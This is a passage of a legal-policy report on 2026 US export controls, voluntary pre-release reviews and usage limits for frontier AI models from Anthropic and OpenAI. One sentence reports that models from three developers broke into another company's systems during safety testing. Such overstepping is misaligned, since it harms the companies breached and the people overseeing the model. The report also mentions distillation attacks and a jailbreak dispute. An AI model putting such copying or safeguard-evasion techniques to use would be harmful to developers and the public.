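2. Giving a person access to a hosted model "releases" it to that person.
3. The regulation on military intelligence can support a licence requirement for every foreign national.
4. The section on emerging technologies lets the department impose interim controls without making a rule first.

The government needs to be right about both technology and release. But it cited the two powers separately, so the order could remain in force even if only one of them is valid.

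### Whether the models are controlled technology

In export law, technology is information for making or using something else, such as the drawings for a jet engine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name the items that Anthropic's models help people develop, produce or use. The word "models" in BIS's definition of technology dates from 1996 or earlier, so it cannot have referred to AI of this kind.

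Model weights fit the definition best, because nobody can run a model without them. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention weights. Mayer Brown thinks this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A court might well read "model" to include the weights. That reading would help the government justify requiring a licence for employees who handle the weights, but not for customers, who never receive them.

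The government could argue instead that a model is software, which the Act also covers. That would weaken its case about foreigners inside the United States, because a deemed export covers technology and source code "but not object code", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*. Object code is the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. A model's weights, a file of billions of numbers, look more like object code than source code, although according to the Harvard essay, access to them probably does count as a release of technology.

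### Whether access is a release

The government's case is weakest on the use of a hosted model. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, technology or source code is released only if a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer that reveals nothing about the model's weights or design.

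BIS has taken this view itself. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

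The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which people send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. This lets them copy some of the model's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers do this to its models. If enough access lets a rival reproduce a model, the government could argue that access amounts to a release.

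The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with a comparison to object code. Engineers can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, though slowly and with difficulty. BIS still excludes object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of extracting technology has not been enough to count as a release.

This comparison probably understates the distillation argument. A distiller can get what it wants without recovering the original model, and Anthropic says that distillation is already happening. But because distillation takes a very large number of queries, it could justify limits on bulk use or on suspicious groups of accounts. Those limits would be much narrower than requiring a licence before a person in Paris could ask a single question.

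Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might themselves be technology. If a model outputs information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks, that information could be a controlled export. Nobody would have to decide whether using the model counts as releasing it, because the answer clearly reaches the user.

His theory has some force when the answer is working attack code, but very little when it is a recipe or a translation. Lutnick's letter did not mention answers or name any controlled item that answers might help someone build. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that answers that do not exist yet are at most a form of potential access. As Rozenshtein recognises, to justify a total ban under this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones,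 which is the same factual question as in the dispute about the jailbreak. An order that barred Anthropic from sending exploit code to foreigners would have fitted the theory better.

The government might also argue that the Act is broader than the regulations. Congress wrote that an export "includes" shipments and releases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that export "means" the things on its own list, so the Act may cover more than that list. But BIS explains in the regulations that they set out how far the government has used its legal authority, and the military intelligence rule requires licences only for exports, re-exports and transfers as the regulations define them. BIS could try to widen its definition, but the Act requires the President to notify two congressional committees first, so Congress would at least have known about the theory.

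### Whether the military intelligence rule can cover everyone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the controls on exports for military intelligence in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries under the tightest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. It names intelligence bodies such as Russia's GRU. BIS may send a company a letter requiring a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach such a body or serve a military intelligence purpose.

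The rule appealed to officials because it applies to any item under the regulations, whether or not it is on the control list. The concern about spies also seemed reasonable. A GRU officer could open an account under a French name, and Anthropic could not reliably tell. Goods often reach hostile countries through friendly ones, so a diversion rule that covered only exports to China or Russia would be easy to evade.

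Even so, it is hard to see how all exports to all foreigners could be "specific exports". If the risk of a spy posing as a customer is enough to justify a licence requirement, BIS could require licences worldwide for almost any online product, and the list of countries would no longer limit its power.

The definition of military intelligence "end use" is also narrow. It covers developing, running or repairing certain weapons and military equipment in support of an intelligence body, and searching foreign software for flaws does not obviously fit. The government would do better to rely on who might use the model, because the rule also covers exports for a military intelligence body, whatever the use.

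BIS reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but under the letter to Anthropic it would also apply to a hospital in Toronto or one of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick eventually restored access by changing the letter's terms rather than by granting licences.

### Whether interim controls can come before a rulemaking

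Section 4817 of the U.S. Code sets up a two-step process. First, the President leads several agencies in identifying emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed each technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work, and they must give the public notice and time to comment. Then the Commerce Secretary imposes controls on technology "identified pursuant to" that process, and may impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

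On the plain wording, the department can use an interim letter instead of writing a full regulation on the control, but it must still identify the technology first. In their 18 June letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo), the four House members asked whether the department had completed the required process for these models and, if not, why it believed it could bypass it. They also asked whether it would use a public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control to other developers, and requested an answer by 26 June.

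Commerce could respond that an interim power is of little use if it has to wait for a slow process to finish. After seeking public comments on what "emerging" and "foundational" mean, BIS itself had found that sorting technologies into the two groups sometimes delayed controls. It decided to call them all "Section 1758 technology", after the section's number in the original Act. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* describes that change. But BIS kept the step of identifying each technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the letter was the department's first use of its power over emerging technologies. Given BIS's earlier work, the use of that power in a private letter was probably what was new.

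Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had taken place because "is informed" letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global. Those departments review ordinary licence applications. His explanation is fair for the military intelligence regulation, under which BIS may notify a company directly. But it does not address the objection about emerging technologies, because Congress required several agencies to take part in identifying them.

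Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method. BIS could publish a temporary entry on its control list, in the holding category 0Y521, that sets technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. Other developers could then check their own models against those thresholds.

### Published software and sanctions law

The regulations do not cover software that is already widely disseminated. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this exception, in section 734.7, gives Anthropic a plausible defence. The exception clearly fits open models, whose weights anyone can download. It is less clear whether it fits Fable 5, which hundreds of millions of people could use but not download.

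Both sides face a difficulty over whether using a hosted model means receiving it. If it does, Anthropic gave Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June, and the model begins to look like published software. If it does not, the exception for published software does not apply, but the government has trouble explaining what Anthropic exported to users. Mythos 5 was never on general sale, so Anthropic could hardly call it published on either view.

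The government could have tried sanctions law instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict many dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers the sanctions. The office's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government would not have needed to argue that a service is a transfer of technology. It might have relied on the emergency already declared in an order on communications technology. However, that order was aimed at technology coming into the United States and at foreign adversaries, not at France or Canada. The sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

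Sanctions law has a further limit, the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using these emergency powers to restrict "informational materials". Section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act forbids the use of that Act against any item that the sanctions statute protects, and section 4817 repeats the protection for emerging technologies. Commerce therefore cannot avoid the Berman Amendment by choosing export law, although the *Harvard Law Review* essay describes the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack.

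Whether a chatbot's answers count as informational materials is unsettled. They are information, and Legion argued in its complaint that they qualify. But the corresponding exception in the sanctions rules covers material that already exists, and a model writes its answer only after someone asks. A court might also distinguish an essay from a working program for breaking into a computer. Whether the order violated freedom of speech is a separate constitutional question.

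### Four people under the same letter

The two meanings of "export" lead to some odd results when applied to individuals. Suppose the engineer in this table is a Canadian citizen on a work visa.

| Person | Foreign person? | Under BIS's usual approach | Under the wording of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer in San Francisco who handles the weights | Yes | Probably a deemed export to Canada, but no licence needed | Licence needed |
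| French user in Paris who types a prompt | Yes | Probably no export | Licence needed, if access is an export |
| US citizen travelling in Berlin who types a prompt | No | Probably no export | Licence needed, if access sends the model abroad |
| Foreign-born permanent resident in Texas | No | No export | No licence needed |

The letter's legal basis is strongest for the Canadian engineer, because she works directly with the technology that runs the model. The government would still have to explain why giving her access created a risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence, since the law treats that access as an export to Canada.

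To require a licence for the French user, the government must rely on its theory of release or its theory about answers. Neither is persuasive if he asks for help with a cover letter, but if he obtains working attack code that is itself controlled, that answer might be an export even though the model never left the server.

The American in Berlin was outside the order as Anthropic described it, because she is not a foreign national. But Lutnick's wording also covered exports "to any destination worldwide", and whether something is an ordinary export does not depend on the recipient's nationality. If letting her use the model amounts to sending it to Germany, Anthropic needed a licence for her too. Carrying the weights to Berlin on a laptop would certainly raise an export question, but typing a prompt there is much less likely to count as an export.

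The permanent resident in Texas did not need a licence under any of these theories, wherever he was born. He still lost access because Anthropic could not separate him from the people the letter covered.

### How far courts can review an order

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or that skip required procedures. Section 4821 of the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and court review. This exemption is a large part of why BIS can act so quickly, but it does not remove the separate notice and comment period that section 4817 requires for emerging technologies.

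Courts can still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Such claims are hard to win, because judges generally ask whether officials clearly exceeded their powers, not whether the decision was wise. Anthropic's complaint that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall would probably fail in such a case. An argument that remote use is not an export, or that Commerce never identified the models as an emerging technology, would have a better chance because it rests on limits in the law.

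The same problem affects the policy Congress wrote into the Act, which is that officials should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of the effect on the economy. Congress also warned that controls imposed by the United States alone tend to work less well when foreigners can easily get the same item elsewhere. That warning seems relevant because Anthropic says the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5. But without ordinary court review, a company has no easy way to make officials take the warning into account.

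The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government might first have disputed Legion's right to sue, because the letter bound only Anthropic. The case ended without a ruling, so the department can send another developer a similar letter with no court decision for or against it.

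### What Congress did before and after

Under the 2018 Act, the chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can request information that the department obtained under the Act, even if the public cannot see it. Other members, such as the four who wrote to Lutnick, do not have that right by themselves.

At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington, asked Kessler about Andy Jassy's call to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the call, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He added that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. This general statement leaves open whether CAISI had assessed Amazon's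 finding before Lutnick sent the letter.

Another Democrat, Ami Bera of California, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler warned that developers who stay outside the process in Trump's June order know his agency has "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models. He did not have to show that a court would uphold those tools, because a developer that doubts the legal theory still has to decide whether to risk prison terms and very large fines to test it.

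Five months before the letter, the House had treated remote access as a gap in the law. It passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud because they cannot buy them. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". His speech and the bill's text are in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

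The vote is evidence against the government's theory, but it is not conclusive. One chamber's view in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Gabe Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who led his party's side of the debate, said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. Still, the House was responding to the reading of the law that BIS had given companies since 2009.

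The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network if the Secretary finds that using the item in this way could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would also add remote access to the clause that authorises "is informed" letters. A future Secretary could then send a letter about a hosted model without calling every prompt an export. But the bill does not amend section 4817, so the power over emerging technologies that Lutnick cited would still cover only exports, re-exports and in-country transfers.

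After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). It had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

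## Request or command: voluntary review and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

The government can delay a model without an export order if the developer agrees to wait. In the last week of June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, and everyone else waited another 13 days. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI and the White House both called their dealings voluntary. How voluntary they were depends largely on what OpenAI had reason to think would happen if it refused.

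### The review under the order of 2 June

Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary review for developers. Under section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

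The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that followed every step could keep a model from the public for well over a month. The order also has no provision for what happens if the testers find a problem, and it gives no official the power to extend the review or block the launch.

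The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under the order's wording, the review would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The threshold is also classified, and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios. A developer may therefore have to approach the government to learn whether the review applies to its model.

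Officials had considered a more demanding system. The May draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, and industry representatives objected that this would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, but both the May draft and the final order ruled out such a requirement for AI.

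Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, applies only to the order's own section on model release. Section 5 leaves all the agencies' other legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still act under export law, and it did so ten days later. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that felt forced into the review could not sue on the ground that Trump had called it voluntary.

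Lawyers and congressional researchers have criticised the design from opposite sides. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial government apparatus behind it, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order came with no new money, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a target. A review that developers really can decline may miss the models that most need it, while one they cannot decline is a licensing system that Congress never passed.

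### Who does the testing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been examining models under agreements with developers long before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. These gave the centre access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. They also left out other leading developers, some of which signed agreements in May 2026.

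In the order, Trump gave the decision about covered models to the NSA. He gave the Commerce Department a consulting role, through the head of the institute that houses CAISI, but did not mention CAISI itself. Choosing the NSA makes some sense for a review focused on hacking, since it employs many people who understand the subject. But the choice moves the decision from a civilian body that developers already worked with to an intelligence agency that rarely explains its decisions.

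CAISI still tested GPT-5.6, but the only public source for this is an unnamed person who spoke to Axios. No results have been published, so the public cannot judge whether the model needed another two weeks of testing.

### How OpenAI came to hold the model back

GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol was the most capable. OpenAI showed the model to officials for about a month before the launch, including at meetings Altman held at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect that officials would approve each customer or that the launch would be limited to around 20 partners.

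The officials were worried about hacking. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it now did so with models of that calibre. OpenAI's own tests suggested less danger. Roytburg and Nolan report that Sol found the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also said it had used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate, because officials were comparing GPT-5.6 with the model that had alarmed them in April, while OpenAI was measuring it against its own threshold.

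On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it. Altman told his staff the same day that OpenAI would limit the launch because the federal government had asked it to, and that doing so was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the two White House bodies that advise on the order's review. OpenAI launched the preview that Friday.

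The people involved described the government's part in choosing customers in noticeably different ways:

| Who was speaking | The government's part | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, in a memo to staff, 25 June | "Approving access customer by customer" | The Information |
| OpenAI, in its launch announcement, 26 June | It had been told who the partners were | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, explaining the process, 26 June | It gave feedback on names that OpenAI sent | Roytburg and Nolan |
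| A White House official, July | It neither required nor granted permission | Axios |

Altman's memo is probably the best guide to how the launch worked, because he was writing to employees who would soon have found out if he was wrong. The announcement was for the public and officials, and OpenAI had reasons to word it gently for both. If the government's "feedback" could remove a name from the list, it amounted to approval. OpenAI did not name the customers, who numbered roughly 20 at first, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether officials turned anyone away.

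The preview ended about when Altman had hoped. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that night that GPT-5.6 would be generally available from Thursday. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary.

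That account is mostly right as a matter of law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait for an answer, but it is hard to believe as a description of the previous two weeks. Officials also had a good reason to avoid the word "approval", because Trump's order disclaims preclearance and an official who admitted to approving the launch would have had to explain which law allowed it.

### When a request becomes coercion

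The Supreme Court has dealt with the difference between a request and a command mainly in free speech cases. Officials may ask, argue and criticise, but they may not threaten to punish a private company to make it suppress speech that the government could not lawfully suppress itself.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone. In its notices, it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation but reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent the lists to local police. One wholesaler, after receiving dozens of notices and visits from a police officer, stopped filling orders and sent unsold copies back. The Court held that the system was unconstitutional censorship, rejecting the state's argument that the wholesaler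 had been free to ignore what was only advice. It observed that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the threat was a regulatory one. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018. By its account, she raised breaches of insurance law and indicated that she would go easier on them if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this would be unconstitutional if it were true. They asked whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, taken in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had used four factors to answer this, which the Court treated as helpful guides:

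- the official's authority over the company
- the wording and tone of the communication
- whether it referred to bad consequences for refusing
- whether the company perceived a threat

None of these is decisive by itself. Even a polite message can be a threat if the sender has enough power, and anger alone doesn't turn criticism into a threat.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made such cases harder to bring. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, the legal right to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. The users had to show that their posts were removed because of officials rather than the platforms' own judgment, and that this was likely to happen again. But the platforms had their own rules on false information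 and had begun to enforce them before much of the pressure.

### The factors in OpenAI's case

The case for coercion is strong on the question of authority. Neither White House office that made the request can fine OpenAI or take its model off the market, but that does not settle the question, because the Rhode Island commission had no such power either. Lutnick, who spoke to Altman that week, had used such a power against OpenAI's main rival 12 days earlier. There is doubt about whether remote access is an export, but it makes little difference here, because a company would lose sales while it waited for a ruling.

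The wording gives less support to the view that the request was a command. Axios and OpenAI both describe the government as asking, and the White House has not published the request. Lutnick reportedly wanted the model to be "approved", which sounds more like licensing, but the word comes from an unnamed source, and a commerce secretary might use it loosely on the telephone. Courteous wording would not help the government much anyway, since the Rhode Island notices also thanked their recipients.

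Whether the request amounted to a command depends largely on whether anyone threatened OpenAI. If Lutnick told Altman that Commerce could treat GPT-5.6 as it had treated Fable 5, the arrangement would look much like the one in *Vullo*. Axios' account of their conversation includes no such threat. Without an explicit threat, a court would have to infer one from the circumstances. David Sacks had already said publicly that officials first asked Anthropic to act and imposed controls when it refused. Fable 5 was still unavailable when OpenAI received its own request, so Altman would have known the risk of refusing without being told.

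Relying too heavily on these circumstances is risky because regulators often punish companies, and other companies notice. If one company's punishment turned every later request to its competitors into a threat, officials could hardly ask for anything. A court would want some sign that officials meant OpenAI to connect the request with Anthropic's punishment, such as a mention of Anthropic in the same call. Kessler's remark to Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for developers outside the process is suggestive, but he made it in July, after OpenAI had agreed to the preview.

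It is also unclear how OpenAI understood the request. The company presented it as voluntary, in contrast to the order Anthropic received. But Altman wrote in his memo that the process was "not our preferred long term model", and OpenAI said in its announcement that limits of this kind keep the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. These statements show that OpenAI was reluctant, but not that it feared the consequences of refusing. The Rhode Island wholesaler testified that he complied to avoid trouble in court. Nobody at OpenAI has said anything comparable in public, although a company that complied out of fear would have an obvious reason to keep quiet.

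On the public evidence, OpenAI had plenty of reason to feel threatened, but there is little direct proof that anyone threatened it. Any such proof would be in call notes, messages and emails. On 3 August, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, "formally or informally", to change a model and raise the prospect of export controls if it does not. They also asked how officials record these demands to comply with public records laws. The senators did not allege that OpenAI had received such a demand.

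### Who could bring a case

The Court's decisions protect speech, so a challenger would first have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is speech. Even then, *Vullo* concerned an official who allegedly wanted to punish a group for its views. The officials who approached OpenAI gave hacking as their reason, and nothing suggests that they disliked any views in the model's output. If releasing a model is not speech, a challenger would have to argue that the officials exceeded their legal powers, which is difficult when they only asked.

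OpenAI had little reason to sue, since it wanted a quick launch and good relations with the people reviewing its next model. A customer could try to sue instead, because the target of government pressure does not have to be the one who complains. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued, not the wholesaler who had received the notices. But under *Murthy*, a customer who went without GPT-5.6 for two weeks would have to show that government pressure, rather than OpenAI's own judgment, caused the delay. According to ABC News, OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools. The government could therefore argue that OpenAI would have started with a small group anyway.

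A company that officials had removed from the customer list, however, could trace its exclusion to the government much more directly than the users in *Murthy*, whose posts social media platforms had removed under their own rules. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request, and Altman's memo described approval of individual customers. But the company would need to know that officials had removed it, and OpenAI kept the list private. Any exclusion had also ended by 9 July, so a judge could no longer order it lifted.

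### The case that OpenAI cooperated freely

Companies often have ordinary reasons to do what governments ask. OpenAI was about to release a model with stronger hacking skills than its earlier ones, and the government knows things about foreign attackers that OpenAI does not. Outside testers might also have found a flaw that would have embarrassed the company after launch. According to Axios, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

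OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cooperate. According to the Congressional Research Service, a memorandum Trump issued on 5 June directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A developer on good terms with the government could hope to sell to those agencies. Such an incentive is different from a threat. If courts treated every hope of government business as coercion, no government contractor could be said to cooperate freely.

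The request also had fairly mild effects. The delay was short, and nobody lost a product they were already using, whereas Anthropic's customers had. Officials who have real doubts about a model do less damage by raising them before the launch than by ordering a withdrawal three days after it. Without such informal arrangements, the government might issue formal orders more often.

This is a good argument for letting officials make requests, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have refused this one. Axios reported earlier that OpenAI had not expected customer-by-customer approval, which suggests that the government wanted more than the company would have offered. The best evidence of free choice would be a developer that declined a similar request and released its model without retaliation. The nearest example is Anthropic, which argued with officials for an afternoon in June and then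 received an export order.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump and now a critic of the administration, told Roytburg and Nolan that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Other critics worry that officials could use such a regime to favour some companies over others. When officials only make a request, the company has no formal refusal that it could appeal.

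### The rules that officials kept private

GPT-5.6 came out before the review under Trump's order existed. OpenAI described the preview as a stopgap and said it wanted a "repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of that process, which the administration finished by its August deadline but declined to publish. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to share rules with everyone just because they were unclassified.

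Officials instead went through the framework with selected companies at a private White House meeting on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those present, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). People briefed on the discussions told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two criteria. "National security risks" sounds broader than the hacking test in Trump's order, so officials may have given themselves room to review models for other dangers.

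During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, so a developer might have to satisfy all of them. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then see nearly the same product as customers, but they would find any problems when these are most expensive for the developer, which has finished training and is preparing to sell the model.

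The framework also stated that it did not restrict open models after their release. The next day, the Daily Signal (2026) reported that officials had told the companies they were considering whether to extend the review to open-weight models.

Companies that were not at the meeting had to rely on leaks. Some in the industry feared that these companies would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quoted critics who warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

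Officials have one good reason to keep their tests for hacking ability secret. If they published the exact methods, developers could train models to pass, and foreign governments would learn what worries American agencies. The order had already classified the test questions. The same reason does not justify hiding how long a review lasts, who runs it or whether a company may withdraw. A developer that does not know those rules will find it harder to refuse a request, because it cannot predict the consequences.

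### The September accord and the autumn releases

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which is part of SpaceX) agreed instead to police themselves. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

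By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The companies did not agree on a date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has examined anything.

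The controls are supposed to stop models getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. One reason is that over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan reported. Those incidents happened before or apart from any public launch, so a review that begins 30 days before release might come too late to prevent another. Auditors and safety teams inside the companies could check models earlier.

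None of the dated commitments requires a company to delay or withdraw a model, so the accord does not change who makes release decisions. It may not stay voluntary, however. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies that expect this to happen have less to gain by breaking the commitments.

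It is unclear how far the government reviewed the autumn's main models before their release. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking ability, which GPT-5.6 had not reached, and OpenAI limited it to businesses at first, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. By OpenAI's own scale, Astra gave officials more reason for concern than GPT-5.6, which they had asked the company to hold back in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations of the model's alignment by the British AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation.

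The White House reportedly asked later that month that new models be kept from British testers, which makes sense only if American officials expected to see such models before release. The request does not show that they had reviewed Astra, or that they later reviewed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But some review of Fable 5.2 is likely, because Anthropic had promised in June to give designated government partners early access to its most advanced models.

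*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI also pulled a planned release of GPT-6.1 in late September amid security worries. A developer may decide on its own to hold back a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. But when the government's reviews and requests are private, customers cannot reliably tell such a decision from one that officials asked for.

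## Terms of use: the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

A developer that sells a model to the government can try to limit what officials do with it. In the winter before the June shutdown, the Department of War and Anthropic clashed over two such limits. The department wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, while Anthropic wanted to exclude lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side initially wanted Claude withdrawn.

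### How a developer keeps a say after a sale

A developer can limit how its model is used by training it to refuse requests, running real-time safeguards such as classifiers, and making customers agree to a usage policy, a list of things they promise not to do. The first two work whether or not the customer cooperates, but the developer has to find out that a customer has broken the usage policy before it can sue or end the contract.

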